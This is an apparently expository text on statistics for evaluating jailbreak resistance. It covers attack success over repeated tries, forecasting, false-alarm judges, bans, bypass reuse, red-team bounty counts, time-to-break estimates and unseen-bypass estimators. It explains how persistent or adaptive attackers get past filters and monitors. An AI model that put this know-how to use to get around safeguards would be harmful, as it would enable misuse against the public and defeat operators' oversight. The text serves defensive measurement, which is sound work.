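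where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. As N grows, the second ratio approaches N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C/N^α, with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β).

The hardest requests determine α. For small t, the share of requests with s below t is proportional to t^α, so a small α means many requests are nearly unbreakable and success grows slowly with N. One passage in the paper reverses this relationship, but the formula is clear.

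With α = 0.4 and β = 4, C is 1.69 and the average s is 9.1%. These are the success rates, compared with those for requests that all have an s of 9.1%:

| Tries per request | ASR@N, Beta(0.4, 4) | ASR@N, all requests alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

Each tenfold increase in tries per request divides the share of requests still unbroken by 10^0.4, or about 2.5. Breaking 95% of requests takes about 6,600 tries per request, and breaking 99% takes about 370,000.

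The same formula shows that a filter gives limited protection against an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose these figures describe a model without a filter, and the operator adds one that blocks 95% of the harmful answers to every request. Each s becomes 20 times smaller, so an attacker needs about 20 times as many tries for the same chance of success. At 1,000 tries, ASR@N falls only from 89% to about 66%.

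### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

The chance of at least one success in N attempts at a request is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, where s is the success rate per attempt. Using the measured rate for s fails for hard requests. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 90% chance of no success in 100 attempts. The measured rate and the forecast would then both be zero, although 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

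Feng and colleagues instead choose the α and β that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, given that each number is itself subject to chance. Under this beta-binomial model, a request with no successes counts as probably hard rather than impossible. Their preferred forecast starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only the fitted α:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

If 26.4% of requests remain unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 tries is 10.5% unbroken, or an ASR@N of 89.5%.

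The researchers tested this forecasting method on 159 HarmBench requests, using three automated attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they made 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates, then forecast ASR@1,000 (the attack success rate within 1,000 tries) from a random 100 of those tries. The mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious forecast. The paper's abstract and the average of the 12 errors in its results table both give 1.66, so the 1.25 in its introduction is incorrect.

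The largest error was 6.05 points, and nine of the 12 forecasts were too low. Errors in percentage points look small when success is close to 100%. In one combination, the forecast success rate was 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%, so the forecast share of unbroken requests (0.29%) was about ten times the true share (0.03%). That ratio is more useful than the error in percentage points to an operator who wants to know how many requests will withstand attack.

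The number of requests matters as well as the number of tries per request. With 100 tries per request, cutting the set from 159 requests to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.9 points. In a simulation with α = 0.4, β = 4 and 10,000 tries in total, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten tries on each of 1,000 requests.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used a beta-binomial fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. They recommend giving the next try to the request with the fewest successes so far. In simulations, this did at least as well as dividing tries equally, and much better when a few requests were far harder than the rest. On real data, they found it difficult to separate the benefit of this allocation from that of the better fit. They also explain that fitting a straight line to the measured success rates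 on a logarithmic plot works poorly because the points all come from the same tries, so their errors are correlated, and because the line can forecast success rates above 100%.

### When two attacks change places

An attack that works better on the first try can be worse over many. Against GPT-4.1-mini, with one of the judges, Feng and colleagues compared two attacks, called A and B here:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
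|---|---|---|
| Fitted α and β | 0.16 and 0.44 | 0.37 and 2.14 |
| ASR@1, from the fit | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@1,000, measured | 75% | 93% |

Attack B had overtaken Attack A by the 15th try. Attack A either works easily on a request or hardly works at all, so repeating it adds little. Attack B has a modest chance on most requests, so its chance of succeeding at least once keeps rising with more tries.

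Which of two filters performs better can depend on the number of attempts, as it did for two models in Angell and colleagues' tests, so a developer has to compare filters at the number of attempts that attackers can realistically make.

### Requests that never succeed and exponents that drift

Under a Beta distribution, every request eventually succeeds. If a share π of requests can never succeed, perhaps because a fixed rule blocks them, the formula becomes

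ASR@N ≈ (1 − π)(1 − C/N^α),

and success levels off at 1 − π. A short test cannot tell an impossible request from a very hard one. In *Escaping Alignment*, which made 10,000 tries at each of 400 requests, up to 43 requests never succeeded under the stricter labels. By the rule of three, each of them could still have an s of up to 3 in 10,000.

The share of requests that can never succeed, π, matters for long extrapolations. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, 0.7% of requests would remain unbroken after a million tries if π were zero, but more than 10% would if π were 0.1. The cautious assumption is that π is zero unless there is a specific reason to think that some requests cannot succeed.

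The Beta distribution may also have the wrong shape. It passed Feng and colleagues' tests of fit in nine of 12 combinations. *Escaping Alignment* tested it over a longer range on two small models, fitting it to at most 100 tries and forecasting up to 10,000. The forecast share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of 1.7 on one model and 1.9 on the other. A rival forecast, which assumed that the logarithm of s roughly follows a bell curve, was off by a factor of 1.2. The measured exponent was not constant either. It rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries.

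If the exponent rises with N, a fit to small N underestimates the attacker's success at larger N. This may be why most of Feng and colleagues' forecasts were too low.

The size of the test set can distort the curve too. Once attackers have succeeded on nearly every request, only the hardest one remains, and the average falls exponentially as it does for that request. *Escaping Alignment* found that this exponential drop began later with larger sets. The exception for Llama 3 8B may partly reflect its set of only 159 requests, since a larger set might have included harder ones.

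### Tries that share their luck

The formula for N tries assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose a tenth of the possible wordings of a request succeed half the time and the rest never do, so s is 5%. If each of ten tries uses a new random wording, at least one succeeds 40% of the time. If all ten use the same random wording, at least one succeeds only 10% of the time, because nine times out of ten that wording never works.

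*Escaping Alignment* models this by giving each wording a difficulty that all its repeats share. A filter can add to the correlation if its verdict depends mostly on the query's wording. A tester who repeats one wording and treats the results as independent will therefore misjudge the chances of an attacker who varies the wording. Kazdan and colleagues also exclude attackers who use earlier replies to choose their next attempt, and whose s can rise from one attempt to the next.

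### False alarms that look like successes

A judge's false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a system that never fails will appear to have an ASR@100 of 9.5% and an ASR@1,000 of 63%. These false alarms also hide the hardest requests, whose true success rates are below one in 1,000.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people read 6,642 answers to attacks, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge, and rated 5,205 of them harmless. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after the researchers corrected for false alarms. In *Escaping Alignment*, people agreed with 14% of one judge's flags on one model and 79% of a stricter judge's flags.

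The choice of judge can change the estimate more than extrapolation error does. For one attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR@1,000 of 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. This gap is almost six times their average forecasting error. Their forecasts predict only the success rate as scored by a given judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag has a 22% chance of being correct, independently of the others, five flags give a 71% chance that at least one is correct. But false alarms on the same request probably have a common cause, so the actual chance may be much lower. False alarms alone are also more likely to produce any fixed number of flags as N grows. With the judge above, a system that never fails has a 26% chance of at least two false alarms in 1,000 tries.

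Having people read the flags avoids this problem. For 159 requests with 1,000 tries each, this judge would produce only about 159 false flags.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) found that repeated sampling raised success considerably even after correcting for false alarms, because most runs contained several harmful answers.

### Bans and rate limits

An operator can limit N directly. If each failed try has a chance b of ending the account, the chance of succeeding before the ban is

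s / [s + b(1 − s)].

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of getting the attacker banned, the attacker has a 9% chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas an attacker with unlimited tries would eventually succeed. A rate limit only delays attackers, unless they give up. A ban may also only delay attackers if they can open another account.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose accounting for bans by adding a time penalty instead of actually banning testers. Testers who attack the system keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have lost one and adds the penalty to their time. The size of the penalty depends on how long it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures. If 1,000 tries would use up 50 accounts and each replacement took two hours, bans would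 add about 100 hours. Real bans would leave the testers less time to look for weaknesses and make the results more erratic. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out commercial models partly because account suspensions kept interrupting such tests.

### From the curve to a deployment

ASR@N describes a set of requests, so a deployment figure also needs the number of attackers and how often each one tries. The running example has 100,000 harm-seeking queries a day and 50 failures, which is an average s of 5 in 10,000. Suppose that s follows a Beta distribution with that average and α = 0.4, which makes β about 800, and that each attacker pursues one randomly chosen request. The same daily total could come from very different groups of people:

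| Attackers per day | Tries each | Chance that an attacker succeeds | Attackers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.05% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.6% | 46 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 28% | 28 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 65% | 6 or 7 |

If attackers keep trying after they succeed, R is 5 in 100 million in every row. To estimate how likely a determined person is to succeed, an operator needs ASR@N and the number of tries per person. It can count each person's tries from its logs only if it can link the accounts that person uses.

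Clymer and colleagues add an estimate of how long attackers are willing to keep trying. They combine this with the measured effort needed to get past the safeguards, then compare the resulting risk with what it would have been if the developer had never released the model.

For a capability that must not leak even once, the total number of tries at the same request matters, no matter who makes them. If all 100,000 daily tries in the example targeted one randomly chosen request, the chance of at least one success would be about 86%, whether the tries came from ten people or 100,000. Per-account limits do little to reduce that total if many people each make only a few tries.

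## Estimating risk when attackers adapt to the filter

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that an attacker learns nothing from a refusal. Suppose instead that someone's first attempt has one chance in 100,000 of succeeding, and that each refusal teaches them enough to raise that chance by another one in 100,000. The chance of at least one success is then 5% after 100 attempts and 99.3% after 1,000. If the chance per attempt stayed at one in 100,000, those figures would be 0.1% and 1%. A tester who watched only the first 100 attempts would probably see no success and have no warning that one was very likely within 1,000.

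Attackers also copy one another's successes, and operators patch the filter when they notice them. Earlier results therefore change both the mix of queries and the per-query failure probability s(x). R still has a definite value for any given day, but past attempts are not a random sample of future ones, so an interval calculated from past traffic can be far too narrow as a forecast.

### Bypasses that people reuse

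One way to handle this is to count bypasses instead of queries. A bypass here means a way past the filter that works reliably until the operator closes it. The average number of failures is

failures per day = (days a bypass stays open / days between discoveries) × uses per day.

If attackers find a bypass every 200 days on average, each stays open for 10 days, and people use it 5,000 times a day, the filter fails an average of 250 times a day.

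Almost no day has a count close to that average. If discoveries come at random times, no bypass is open on 95% of days, so those days have no failures of this kind. Most of the other days have 5,000. Even an audit that catches every failure has an 82% chance of finding none of this kind if it covers 30 consecutive days, and a 15% chance if it covers a whole year. To estimate the average to within about 20%, the operator would need to observe about 25 bypasses, which would take almost 14 years, and the filter, the model and the attackers would all have changed long before then.

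The filter's miss rate on ordinary harmful answers does not appear in the formula. Closing bypasses after one day instead of ten would cut the average from 250 failures a day to 25, the same reduction as making bypasses ten times harder to find. Closing a bypass quickly matters even more if it spreads. If its use doubles every day, about half of the failures happen on the last day, so closing it one day earlier roughly halves the total.

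The time a bypass stays open is hard to estimate because operators can only time the bypasses they notice. Suppose nine out of ten close after one day and the tenth stays open for 91 days. The average is 10 days, but the tenth bypass causes 91% of the failures. An operator who never noticed it would estimate about 23 failures a day instead of 250. Staff can partly correct for this by using a newly found bypass from ordinary accounts and timing how long the monitoring team takes to notice.

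For a harm that must not happen even once, the number of bypasses matters more than how long each stays open. If attackers find one every 200 days on average, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one within a year, and using it once may be enough to cause the harm. Quick patching still helps if the harm takes sustained assistance. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and gives this as a reason to worry less about a single answer that slips past one layer of its safeguards against biological weapons. If that help had to extend over 30 days, one bypass that was patched after ten days would not be enough, though an attacker who had prepared the questions could ask many of them on the first day.

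### Counts from Anthropic's red-teaming

Results from red-teamers, who attack a system to test it, give some idea of how often attackers find bypasses. Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties of up to $35,000 for attacks on four successive classifier systems, ending with Anthropic's probe-based cascade. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and each answer had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's, scored against a rubric.

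These are the counts, with exact 95% intervals calculated as if every query were an independent trial:

| System | Queries | Vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 21 |
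| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

The rates fall from the first system to the last, but all four intervals overlap. The second system's rate is half the first's, but if the two were equally vulnerable, a difference at least this large in the second's favor would still occur about 25% of the time, according to a one-sided exact test. The same test gives 11% for the third system against the first and 15% for the fourth against the first. Testers would need roughly 1.8 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a twofold difference at the 5% significance level.

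The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and testing this pooled rate against the first system's gives a p-value of 4.5%. This is modest evidence of an improvement, and it is weaker than it looks because the choice to pool came after the counts were known.

These intervals understate the uncertainty, because one participant's queries are not independent trials. The denominator also depends on the filter. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter filter would push more users over that threshold and add their queries to the total, which would lower the apparent discovery rate.

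The rules also changed between the second campaign and the third. Participants no longer had to spend credits on queries, and they received sample questions with scoring rubrics. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and shifted the rewards towards attacks that worked on all eight. Free queries probably lower the number of discoveries per query, because people use them less carefully, while the rubrics probably raise it. Nobody can separate these effects from the effect of the better classifiers.

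A rate of 5 per million measures how often people found a new attack. It is also not an estimate of R, because people can reuse an attack as often as they like until someone blocks it.

### When stronger attackers try

No single attack in the bounty programme got the third system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. With no such success in 569,000 queries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 5 per million queries. But Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for this system, using substantial effort and automated tools. The limit was therefore valid, if at all, only for the kind of people who took part in the programme.

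The earlier design has a similar history. It looked promising after the roughly 3,000 hours of red-teaming reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. Cunningham and colleagues later attacked their own version of it and counted 13 vulnerabilities, four of which worked on all eight questions. The people who found those four reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

A red-teaming campaign with no successful attacks is weaker evidence that a filter is reliable than the same number of ordinary queries with no harmful outputs let through. Ordinary queries resemble the ones that will follow them, but a future attacker may be more skilled than anyone in the campaign and will know about attacks that its participants had never seen.

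### Time to the first break

Hours of effort are a more natural unit than queries for a determined attacker. They need some care, because many searches end without success.

Suppose ten teams attack a filter. Six break it, after 10, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 90 hours. The other four give up after 50, 80, 100 and 100 hours. The successful teams took 42 hours on average, but this figure leaves out 330 hours of failed work. Statisticians call the four unfinished searches censored observations, because we know only that a break would have taken longer. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends with some patients still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis.

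The simplest method assumes that the chance of a break is the same in every hour. The estimated rate is then the number of breaks divided by all the hours spent, here 6/580, or one break per 97 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method drops that assumption. At each break, it multiplies the share of searches that have not yet succeeded by the fraction of the remaining teams that carried on without a break:

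| Hours | Teams still searching | Estimated share with no break yet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 9 | 80% |
| 30 | 8 | 70% |
| 40 | 7 | 60% |
| 60 | 5 | 48% |
| 90 | 3 | 32% |

The median time to a break is therefore 60 hours, while the median among successful teams is 35. Both methods assume that teams stop for reasons unrelated to their chance of success. If teams stop because they are making no progress, the true times are longer than the estimates.

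The difference is much larger in Anthropic's data. The one high-risk vulnerability in the final system took its finder 30 hours, but participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours in total. The estimated rate is therefore one per 1,736 hours, with a 95% interval from one per 310 hours to one per 69,000. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions, so the rate of such attacks is at most about one per 580 hours for attackers like these.

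The discovery interval in the reuse model can be estimated from the rate of breaks per hour of attacker effort. At one break per 1,736 hours, attackers would find a new bypass about every 200 days if they spent nine hours a day in total worldwide, and about every two days if 100 people each spent nine hours a day. The number of hours real attackers spend therefore matters as much as the strength of the filter, and is much harder to find out.

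### The UK AI Security Institute's times

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. An expert used a publicly known weakness to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system in 10 minutes, but needed more than seven hours to develop a new one for the second. The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

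Seven hours is about 40 times as long as 10 minutes, but each time comes from a single test. If each system had a constant chance per hour of being broken, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to 1,600. The second expert also had to develop a new attack, which is further evidence that the second system was harder to break, but the true ratio could easily be 5 or 200.

The time needed to break a system also differs greatly between kinds of harm. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about such tests, reports that breaking the same model took about five hours for a narrow category of biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. Developers have put most of their effort into defending against the first category, so an operator should not apply its times to the rest.

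More recent results concern cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in OpenAI's set. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, often within hours. For GPT-6 Astra, four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required that the model still be able to do the harmful task under attack. Those four searches are censored observations, so their value as evidence about Astra depends on how many hours each organisation spent.

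The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. In the GPT-5.6 tests, for example, they could read the safety monitor's reasoning and see in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company also switched off account bans for the institute during an earlier series of biological tests. By the end of that series, developing a universal attack triggered so many moderation flags that an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. The published times are therefore closer to the minimum an expert would need than to a forecast for a typical attacker.

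The amount an attacker can do in an hour also changes over time. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reports 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work, but adds that newer automated attackers achieve more with the same computing power. If attackers' tools improve as fast as filters do, a filter that takes seven hours to break in 2026 is stronger than one that took seven hours in 2025.

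### What a patch changes

A patch can reduce failures by closing a bypass, and perhaps by making the next one harder to find. There is good evidence for the first effect. OpenAI's automated search found one universal jailbreak that let GPT-5.6 complete 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with all safeguards running. After OpenAI added further protections, it completed none. When OpenAI later tested known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them on Astra, none produced a working exploit on its benchmark.

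The second effect is much less certain. During the same testing of Astra, searches for new techniques found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed. The UK AI Security Institute expects further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those it has already reported. In the 2025 collaboration, however, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger over about three months of testing and repair, during which it reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities.

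Scores on a fixed set of attacks are not enough to estimate the risk from attackers who adapt. On one set of jailbreaks for severe biological requests, the share that failed rose from 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 98% for Astra. This is a large improvement against those attacks, but an attacker who sees them fail will try something else.

A better measure is whether each new bypass takes more effort to find than the last, but this measure is noisy. Even if the chance of discovery per hour stays constant, the second search will take at least 19 times as long as the first in one case out of 20. A tester with only two discovery times would therefore need to see at least a 19-fold increase before concluding at the 5% level that patching had helped. With more discovery times, testers can detect smaller changes, provided that their skill stays about the same.

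The effect of closing a bypass also depends on how many others remain. If there are 20 that are equally easy to find, closing one lowers the discovery rate by 5%. If attackers can keep inventing new ones, closing one may not lower the rate at all, and the operator's main gain is that each bypass stays open for less time.

Some bypasses exploit faults outside the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as effective jailbreaks, and the institute found configuration errors that let content pass without triggering OpenAI's moderation. A miss rate measured on the classifier alone does not count these bypasses. Configuration problems can also prevent evaluators from verifying a fix. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because the copy it received had a configuration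 problem.

Repairs can be quick once the operator knows what to fix. OpenAI says it fixed two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another government testing body. Someone who wants to use a bypass will not report it, so most of the 10 days in the reuse model would pass before the operator notices the bypass.

### Estimating the failures nobody has found

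Known bypasses also provide some information about unknown ones. If testers keep finding the same few, they probably already know most of the bypasses they can find, but if nearly every discovery is new, many more probably remain.

The Good–Turing estimator turns this into a number. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised the approach during wartime codebreaking, and ecologists use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they have not yet seen. If f₁ is the number of kinds of failure that appeared exactly once in n attempts, the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about

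f₁ / n.

Suppose a tester makes 100,000 attempts and sees 40 failures of 12 kinds. Five kinds appeared once, three appeared twice, and four appeared more often. The overall failure rate is 40 in 100,000, and the chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 5 in 100,000. The second figure also estimates the failure rate that would remain if the developer completely fixed all 12 known kinds, even though a retest on the 40 known failures would then find none.

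A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen kinds as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. Here it gives 25/6, or about four. This is a cautious minimum, because the data contain no evidence of kinds that are rare enough. The Good–Turing estimate can also be too low. When f₁ is zero, it puts the combined rate of unseen kinds at zero, although by the rule of three that rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000.

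*STADS* (2018), by Marcel Böhme, applies these estimators to fuzzing, which means running software on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. The "species" are the software's distinct behaviours, such as the paths an input can take through its code. Most of these are harmless, so a tester can estimate the chance that the next input produces a new behaviour even if no input has caused a crash. If every new bug would show up as a new behaviour, that chance is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a bug. Chatbot conversations have no equally natural unit. Someone has to judge whether two jailbreaks with the same idea but different wording are one kind or two, and the estimate depends on that judgement.

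The estimators also assume that the chance of hitting each species stays roughly constant during the test. Many fuzzers violate this assumption because they generate more inputs like those that revealed something new. *STADS* calls the resulting error adaptive sampling bias and treats its size as something to measure by experiment.

Red-teamers adapt in the same way, and the error can go in either direction:

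- A tester who discovers a bypass may send 20 variations to improve it. The bypass then counts as seen 20 times instead of once. If it was the only one that would have appeared once, f₁ falls to zero and the estimate becomes far too low.
- A tester who is learning has a better chance on the next attempt than on past ones, so an estimate based on the whole record is again too low.
- If the developer patches each bypass as soon as someone reports it, nobody else can find it. Every bypass then appears only once, and the estimate is too high.

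Counting by team instead of by query solves the first problem. Each team counts as one attempt, and each bypass counts at most once per team. The developer can solve the third problem by keeping an unpatched copy of the system available to all teams until the campaign ends. Neither change addresses learning, or future attackers who know more than the teams did.

Rediscoveries are worth recording because Anthropic's published total of 13 vulnerabilities could reflect 13 different attacks or repeated reports of a few. If 13 people each found a different attack, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next query reveals a new one is 13 in 695,000. That equals the observed discovery rate and gives no sign that new attacks are becoming rarer. If the 13 reports described only four attacks, one of which appeared once, the estimate is 1 in 695,000.

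### Average rates and worst cases

Developers therefore have two kinds of evidence. Audits, replay and sampling estimate the average rate over the queries that people send. Red-teamers look for the worst case, the query or strategy that does the most damage, and measure how hard it is to find.

Fixed test sets and adaptive attacks can give very different impressions of the same system. On a fixed set of difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biological cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. Meanwhile, the UK AI Security Institute was finding universal cyber jailbreaks within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. The monitoring's average miss rate of 19.4% on the cyber examples does not describe its miss rate against someone who has one of those jailbreaks.

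The reason to test the worst case is that attackers choose their queries. An average over today's traffic gives almost no weight to a bypass that nobody has found yet, but that bypass may cause most of the harm a month later.

But if skilled testers break every system they are given, finding a universal jailbreak no longer distinguishes a weak filter from a strong one. The useful results are how much effort the jailbreak took, what access the testers had, how many kinds of request it worked on, and how useful the answers were. Even these depend heavily on who was testing, as the outside experts' success against Anthropic's third system showed.

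Worst-case tests also cannot show how many failures to expect. Suppose an expert can break either of two services in seven hours, so a red team would give both the same score. One service attracts ten attackers and closes each bypass in one day, while the other attracts 1,000 equally active attackers and takes 30 days. If people use every open bypass equally often, the second service will have 3,000 times as many failures.

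For common, limited harms, the average rate is still the better guide, with an allowance for bursts when a bypass spreads. For severe harms, developers need the red team's figures for how much effort a bypass takes, and the operator's logs to estimate how many people are trying and how quickly the monitoring team notices a success. Detection time is probably the easiest of these to improve, and the operator can measure it directly by running drills.
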